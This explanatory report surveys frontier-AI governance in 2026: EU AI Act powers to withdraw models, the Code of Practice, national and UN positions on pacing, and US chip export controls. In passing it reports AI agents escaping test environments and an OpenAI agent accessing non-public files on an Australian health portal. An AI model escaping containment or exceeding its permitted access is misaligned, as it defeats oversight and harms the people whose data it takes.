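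The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the factors it should consider, including benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. This makes the European rule harder to evade than the fixed compute threshold in the US FRONTIER Act.

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when it knows that a model will cross the threshold. That is usually before training ends, because companies have to plan so much computing in advance. Article 55 then requires the developer to:

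- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

Article 53 also requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. These are all step 2 duties, and a company does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

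### From a questionnaire to a recall

Only the Commission can enforce the model rules, which it does through its AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. Its powers become more intrusive through the articles that Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists in order:

1. **Alerts (Articles 89 and 90).** Businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer, and the scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a specific risk.

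2. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. It has to give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or there is a systemic risk to investigate, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand technical access, including to source code.

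4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes back or disables copies already in use.

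Before using most of these powers, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers safeguards during talks about measures, the Commission can make those safeguards legally binding.

Article 93 says that the Commission may "request" these measures, but under Article 101 it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A laboratory with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to breaking the model rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. Article 101 does not provide for daily fines, so a rich company could in theory pay and go on selling, at the risk of a second case.

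As Article 93 is worded, the Commission needs a completed evaluation before it can order safeguards against a systemic risk, but not before it can restrict or withdraw a model. It still must show that the step is "necessary and appropriate" and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. The company can then go to the EU's courts.

This is halt power (step 4) at the release stage, and it covers a market of about 450 million people. As with Italy's block on ChatGPT, the developer could still sell elsewhere and train a successor.

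### A dangerous model that stays in America

Suppose a laboratory in California trains a model that is extremely good at hacking, lets only its own researchers use it and never offers it to Europeans.

The withdrawal power doesn't help in this case, because a company can't withdraw a model it has never made available. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The other powers probably don't apply either. Article 2 applies the model rules to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. On this reading, the laboratory would not have to notify the Commission, assess the risks or give an evaluator access.

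Lawyers disagree because of recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's preamble. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. On a broad reading, the most dangerous models therefore get no exemption for internal use. Opponents of this reading reply that EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles, and the Act's articles concern models placed on the market. In a 2025 memorandum, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found several ways the Act could apply to internal use, along with serious objections to them.

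The broad reading is most convincing when the model helps run a product that Europeans buy. A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in France is arguably essential to that product. The same claim is much harder to make about a model that only runs experiments in California for a system that does not exist yet, and that use matters most for recursive self-improvement.

Small changes to the case would help the Commission. If staff in the laboratory's Dublin office used the model, the laboratory might be putting an AI system into service in the EU for its own use, which Article 2 does cover. If the model helped to build a successor that the laboratory then sold in Europe, Article 55 would require the laboratory to assess the risks from the successor's development. The Commission could then ask what the internal model had done, but only after the self-improvement had happened.

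Even on the broadest reading of the law, the Commission would first have to find out that an unreleased model existed, and it could then only fine an American company for what it did in America. The gap matters in practice, since the attack on Hugging Face began with such a model.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and signatories must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control.

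Each company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, usually by describing levels of capability, and explains its reasons to the AI Office. Under Measure 4.2, it may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must act before going ahead. It can add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it, and must then reassess the risks.

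Unlike Article 93's withdrawal power, the promise covers development and use, as do the Seoul commitments of 2024. The company still defines unacceptable risk itself, but a regulator reads its reasoning and can challenge it, which is the main improvement on Seoul. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, and for a first report within two days of an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

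By August 2025 the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed.

Article 55 lets companies rely on the code to show that they comply with the law, and those that don't sign must show it another way. Breaking the code is not itself an offence. But a signatory that carried on with a model it had judged too risky would lose its easiest defence, and the Commission could then investigate it for breaking Article 55. The promise therefore has some legal force, at least for models the Act covers.

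### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. On the eve of enforcement, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called it "an important step towards AI that people and businesses can understand and trust" (Fortune, 2026).

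Around the end of August, the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* reports that the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, and that the AI Office's unit for evaluating frontier models has 36 people. That is little more than one person per company contacted, although many of those companies are probably nowhere near the frontier. The EU's cybersecurity agency adds some capacity. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the agency had access to most of the latest models and was testing them.

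By early December the Commission was not known to have gone beyond these requests to a formal evaluation, restriction or fine under the model rules. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and regulators normally start with a questionnaire. But nobody yet knows whether the Commission would use its power of withdrawal against a popular American model, or how Washington would react if it did.

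### Von der Leyen's change of tone

Two days after Amodei's first essay, reporters asked Regnier whether the Commission wanted frontier AI to speed up or slow down. He said the Commission favoured innovation that complied with the AI Act. Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* reports that he left companies to decide whether to stop developing unsafe models. He knew of no contact from Anthropic about its plan, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

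Von der Leyen was far more direct in her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September. She warned that new models would make hacking possible on an unprecedented scale and that adversaries would soon have them. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reported that she described AI agents that had escaped their test environments as an early sign of worse to come. Company heads were saying it was time to slow down self-improving models and "pace the frontier", and she argued that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

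The European Commission president's concrete offer was a meeting with frontier labs. Reuters overstated this when it said she had backed calls for a pause, in a report carried as Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of initiatives from her speech, says the meeting would discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The companies would still decide how far to slow down, so the offer is step 1. The meeting is not known to have taken place by early December.

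Some people who want stricter rules criticized the speech. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness, but said Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a credible answer to what it would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale".

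The Commission could have offered more. On the day Amodei published his plan, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, argued that Europe had already made much of it law. That is fair for outside testing, although the code does not require companies to give evaluators an employee's access. It is wrong about the antitrust waiver, because the EU's founding treaty forbids companies to agree limits on "technical development", which nearly describes pacing. The treaty exempts agreements that bring consumers enough benefit, and the Commission, which enforces the ban, can tell companies in advance how it would treat a new kind of agreement. A guidance letter on pacing would help the laboratories more than a meeting, but von der Leyen is not known to have proposed one.

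Europe also had fairly little to lose from her position. In the same speech she said, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. A slower frontier would do European companies little harm and give them time to catch up. Access to American models is more sensitive. Euronews (2026) reported that when Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June, Regnier called AI risk a shared challenge and said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He was objecting to unequal treatment rather than to caution, so his response does not contradict von der Leyen. But it suggests that the Commission would find it painful to withdraw a model that European businesses had come to depend on.

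### The pressure to catch up

Much of the EU's policy works against slowing AI. Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called slow growth an "existential challenge" in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, and the Commission promised in early 2025 to reduce the regulatory burden. Draghi later complained that the AI rules went too far. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera defended them in September 2025 and opposed "stopping the clock", according to CADE's *European competition chief says she does not support 'stop-the-clock' moves*.

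The EU has delayed some of the AI Act's rules. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's duties on "high-risk" AI were due to begin. These duties cover uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The law delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

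The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models or the power to withdraw those models, so it has little direct effect on whether the EU can stop one. It matters more as a sign of which arguments persuade EU policymakers. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the technology industry to deregulate.

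The EU also wants much more computing power. Its main project is a set of seven AI "gigafactories", data centres that the Commission has said would hold about 100,000 advanced chips each. At an H100's practical speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one gigafactory would reach the systemic-risk threshold in about three days:

10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours

European companies could use that capacity to run existing models in hospitals and factories, but they could also use it to train frontier models. This is hypothetical for now. The gigafactories have stalled in a dispute over how much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*.

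That summit, on 13 November, was the first at which EU leaders discussed AI strategy in depth. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, spoke about competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton spoke about safety. Afterwards, von der Leyen said the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for the gigafactories and needed at least €500 billion of investment in "tech sovereignty", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, asked for significant extra funding. He also thought the EU's experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards, according to InfoCom. No agreement on the pace of AI development was reported, and the leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

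Individual leaders did not address the slowdown in their reported remarks there either. Emmanuel Macron wrote that Europe had everything it needed to stay in the race but no time to lose, and he wanted European companies to get the first big contracts, according to cash.ch's *Von der Leyen: Halbe Billion Euro Investitionen für KI nötig*. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, told reporters, "I hate the mantra that Europe has somehow lost the AI race" (Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine*).

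On 30 November, the day the new American essays came out, von der Leyen received a plan for industrial AI from her special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. He recommended simpler rules and enough new computing capacity to give Europe 15% of the world's total by 2030, and warned that Europe would fall further behind without immediate action, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are un nou plan de acțiune pentru a alimenta economia europeană*. Three days later, von der Leyen called for clear rules and human control in a video message to an AI conference. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen: IA trebuie să fie în slujba oamenilor*, which covers the message, includes nothing about slowing AI development.

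Some EU ministers responded to the renewed warnings when they met in Brussels on 1 December. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which draws on a Politico report, gives their positions. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers of advanced models. His French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to play an important part in shaping AI safety rules. Neither is reported to have supported or rejected Amodei's waiting period. Hungary's technology minister went furthest, urging the EU to take a common position and start work on an international agreement. His government had already proposed putting outside evaluators inside the frontier laboratories.

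## Has any other government called for a moratorium?

As of early December 2026, no head of government, minister or national parliament outside the United States, China, Britain and the EU institutions is known to have called for a general moratorium on frontier AI. A minister in a small country could have done so without the foreign press noticing. Most of those who have called for one are outside government, such as the campaigners whose appeal is listed in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Former presidents and prime ministers have called for urgent regulation, as in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. Serving leaders have more to lose by speaking out, because their countries want American investment and models.

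### The Call for Control

Many governments have supported something milder. On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's first pacing essay, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations. The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), holds that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It has three requests:

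1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

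The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* counted 22 states, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries by the next day. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch. India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea were also missing.

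The signatories repeated the warning that AI development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", but they did not ask anyone to slow it. The statement is at step 1 on the scale of restriction. The first two requests would reach step 2 if governments put them into law, since companies can't make a test mandatory for themselves. Testing before release would also not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

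The third request is more ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would also prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN label. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the Security Council, but it cannot itself shut a reactor. An exact copy for AI could detect a forbidden training run but would depend on governments to stop it, and the power to "convene states" would only let it call them to a meeting.

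Some critics thought the statement was too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, replied for the Future of Life Institute that every country should license frontier systems, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A small country could bar a company without waiting for a treaty, but it would lose access to the company's products, and the lost sales would barely affect the company.

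France organised a separate appeal, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text was too weak. The companies would operate the shutdown mechanisms, so the promise gives governments no power to halt the models.

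### Positions elsewhere

Other governments range from mild support for oversight to active promotion of AI.

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Canada | Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the September statement. In October his AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an "international technology stability board". |
| Japan | A 2025 law promotes AI and contains no penalties. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said that states could monitor models in different ways. |
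| South Korea | A law in force since January 2026 puts safety duties on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (step 2). The government wants the country to be one of the top three AI powers. |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would ban certain uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, but would not cap training. |
| Gulf states | The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed the September statement. The UAE is also building a data-centre campus with American partners, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. |
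| Switzerland | The government decided in February 2025 to rely mostly on existing laws and a European treaty. It will host the next global AI summit in 2027. |
| Singapore | Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed the statement and wrote on 22 September that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". |
| Holy See | In December 2023 Pope Francis asked for a "binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI. |

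*400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), an article about an open letter from 400 scientists, reports Solomon's idea, and AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports Wong's remark. The name of Solomon's board resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney once chaired. The FSB coordinates financial regulators and publishes standards, but countries decide whether to adopt them.

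The Pope's request went furthest in form, because he wanted a binding treaty to regulate both the development and use of AI. But he did not ask for a halt or specify a limit on training.

### India's summit

India hosted the fourth global AI summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It organised the summit largely around access and development, after earlier ones on safety at Bletchley and "action" in Paris. India wanted poorer countries to get computing power, data, skills, and AI that worked in their own languages. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a closing declaration in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and set no limit on frontier training.

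India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 lean against a slowdown. They include a principle called "Innovation over Restraint", which puts responsible innovation ahead of cautionary restraint when other things are equal. The guidelines allow restraint where the danger is clear enough, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants it.

The Indian government is also paying for computing through its national AI programme, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion and offers researchers and start-ups subsidised use of some 38,000 chips. A 100-day training run at the Californian threshold would need fewer chips, about 29,000 H100s, but the Indian chips are of several types and shared among many users.

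Lord Hunt, a British peer who has pressed ministers on superintelligence, published *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* during the New Delhi summit. He worried that calls for a prohibition would go unheard while countries competed for investment from the AI companies. He also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. No government is known to have taken up that offer at the summit.

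### Would a freeze lock in the leaders?

India has historical reasons to distrust a freeze. It never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to build any. Indian politicians have called this "nuclear apartheid". IAEA inspectors check compliance with that treaty, so Støre's comparison may put off some of the countries whose support he needs.

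Speakers raised similar fears at a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary technology rules. In December 2024, Russia objected to Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. Russia has strategic reasons to object, but countries that do not trust Russia may share the complaint.

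Whether a freeze would lock in the leaders depends on its design. A cap near today's frontier would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while everyone else caught up. A low cap would preserve their lead if existing models stayed in use. The treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would limit training to 10^24 operations, so a country starting late could not train its own equivalent of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 38 times as much computation. Meta gave that model away in 2024. The treaty would also put many universities' computing clusters under supervision.

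Countries without frontier laboratories also have reasons to want restraint. They would share the consequences of a loss of control but receive little of the profit from taking the risk. Hunt argues that no country gains from losing control of AI, not even the military powers with the most reason to want an advantage. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, makes the broader claim that superintelligent systems could overpower governments and undermine the sovereignty of every nation. If he is right, the Indian and Kenyan governments would have as much reason to prevent superintelligence as the American government.

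A slowdown would also give these countries time to put existing models to use. But it would delay better ones, and a country with too few doctors may badly want a better medical model next year. The case for restraint therefore looks stronger the more likely a disaster seems, and governments outside the leading countries have few specialists of their own to judge that likelihood.

A country with no frontier developer gives up little by asking others to slow down, so the US and Chinese governments can easily ignore the request. A few countries have more influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands signed the September statement, but neither it nor South Korea is known to have offered to use its place in the supply chain to slow all developers,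 including American ones.

### Australia and the OpenAI agent

Australia has no frontier laboratory, but an AI developed abroad affected it in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered a government health-data portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement on 21 September. Two days later, he told reporters in New York that the agent had accessed non-public as well as public files, according to The Indian Express article *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

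Albanese is not reported to have asked OpenAI to pause training or to have supported a moratorium. His disclosure does support the statement's request for shared incident reports, because the public learned of the intrusion about three months after it happened. Faster reporting would help a government fix the vulnerability and warn others, though it would not stop the next agent.

Australia has little power to order a pause. In 2024 its government proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied mainly on existing laws. The federal offence of unauthorised access to data requires intent, which is also a weakness of the American hacking law. Australia could make OpenAI's access to its market depend on incident reports or outside testing, which would be more realistic than trying to halt a training run in the United States and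 would fit what Albanese signed.

### Bans on weapons, and red lines

Some governments want prohibitions on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, rather than on frontier AI. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons and three voted against. The Holy See has long supported a moratorium on developing them. According to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials at a September 2026 forum in New York, co-sponsored by six governments, called for talks on a binding treaty to begin that November.

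A treaty to "ban killer robots" would not restrict frontier training, so news that a government supports one is not evidence that it wants to slow AI. Developers could still build much more capable models, as long as armed forces did not let those models choose whom to kill. The weapons campaign shows that many governments will support a firm prohibition when it covers a narrow use that few businesses depend on.

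Campaigners have tried to extend this approach to AI in general. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people backed it, including ten Nobel laureates and former heads of state, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* distinguished it from the calls for a pause.

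In principle, red lines restrict particular behaviour, not the speed of development. The distinction is less clear for some of the red lines the organisers suggest, such as a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. Enforcing that ban would require a government to control what companies do with models internally, which few government proposals would allow. With less than a month left before the deadline, no government was known to have backed the ban as a binding rule, and there was no international agreement.

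The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI mentions a moratorium but does not require one. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland. Parties must assess whether they need "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause covers only uses of AI, so it would not apply to training a more capable model.

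### What the United Nations can do

In 2026, national delegations mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address on 22 September to call for "responsible pacing". He also wanted a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", as quoted in The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'*. His language was closer to the companies' than anything in the Finnish and Norwegian statement. But a secretary-general does not speak for any government and cannot make states do anything.

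The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel's 40 experts review evidence and publish reports, while the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year. Under the resolution, the panel covers only non-military AI, and its summary reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can warn governments of a growing danger, but its job is not to tell them to stop AI development. Even so, the United States opposed the panel's membership, which the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to two.

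In its first thematic brief, on 21 September, the panel examined the attack on Hugging Face and warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre. Neither body can inspect a laboratory, demand documents or block a model.

The Security Council has much more power. It discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), and again in 2025. Its session on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue addressed the session, and that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for frontier AI to be licensed.

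The governments disagreed about how far to go:

- **France**, which convened the meeting, argued that AI gives more people access to expertise that could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).
- **Britain's** foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He wanted a single set of global standards.
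- **The United States** rejected both a pause and new global institutions. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", as quoted by Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.
- **China's** ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He wanted countries to "attach equal importance to development and security".

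None of these four is reported to have asked for a slower pace, and only Kratsios is reported to have mentioned a pause. He gave a reason that Rishi Sunak had also used in 2023: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." This is true of detailed technical rules but less true of a rule requiring a company to pass a test before going ahead. Regulators have approved useful medicines without knowing exactly how they worked, because trials had shown they were safe enough.

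Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state once it finds a threat to international peace. France's argument about weapons matters legally because it would bring AI within the Council's powers. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the Council ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. In principle, it could likewise order every country to stop training runs above a certain size.

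The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order, and the United States has made its view clear. A narrower resolution might have a chance. Amodei asked the Council to start with an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, and in 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help enforce the existing ban on them. Such a resolution could require countries to have models tested for biological risks before release, but developers whose models passed could continue at full speed.

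## Which government measures already slow AI under other names?

Several kinds of government measure restrict frontier AI without anyone calling them a slowdown. One kind is export controls, which the US Commerce Department used in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline. In September the US government told the Security Council that it would not pause AI. Two months later it issued an export control intended to make training advanced models harder, though only for companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Some states, cities and small countries have also stopped approving data centres because they are short of electricity or water.

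### Limits on China's computing power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the licensing system, restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS blocked H800 sales to China in October 2023 with rules that reinforced the first set, according to *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. In December 2024 it also targeted Chinese production, aiming to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI, according to *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*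 (2024).

Trump has loosened these controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The following month BIS began to consider H200 licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials at first turned the chips away, and later that Beijing had approved the purchase of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The approval did not guarantee that Nvidia would deliver the chips, but in 100 days that many could carry out about 14 training runs at California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

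Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly cover foreign data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies there built data centres to serve China, and some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China.

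The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this trade. BIS wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the new restrictions would "undermine" the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The stated reason is that such models could help a hostile state to develop weapons, spy and carry out cyberattacks. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses covered chips to give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

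1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750. At the practical speed used earlier for the H100, 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule should prevent Chinese companies from renting enough chips for a frontier training run without a licence. It would not prevent smaller runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same training would take about five months on 760 similar chips.

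A Chinese company could rent up to the limit from several unconnected data centres and use them to serve customers. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that data centres sharing a workload count together towards the limit, so the company could not easily combine them for one big training run. The gap is wider for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. These need no licence, but a data centre could use the same chips to train a language model, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

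The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except to companies with American headquarters that meet reporting conditions. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the U.S. chip export rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

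### Have the chip controls slowed Chinese training?

The November rule is too new to judge. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case. There is more evidence about the older controls, and some of the best comes from Chinese developers.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less computation to train it. A month later Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next generation. Chinese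 developers have an interest in looser controls, but they also want to impress customers, so an admission that their models are weaker deserves some weight.

In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's dataset, and China had 15%. The gap between their models is smaller. Epoch found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Export controls probably explain only part of that delay, since American companies also started earlier and spent more, but nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls.

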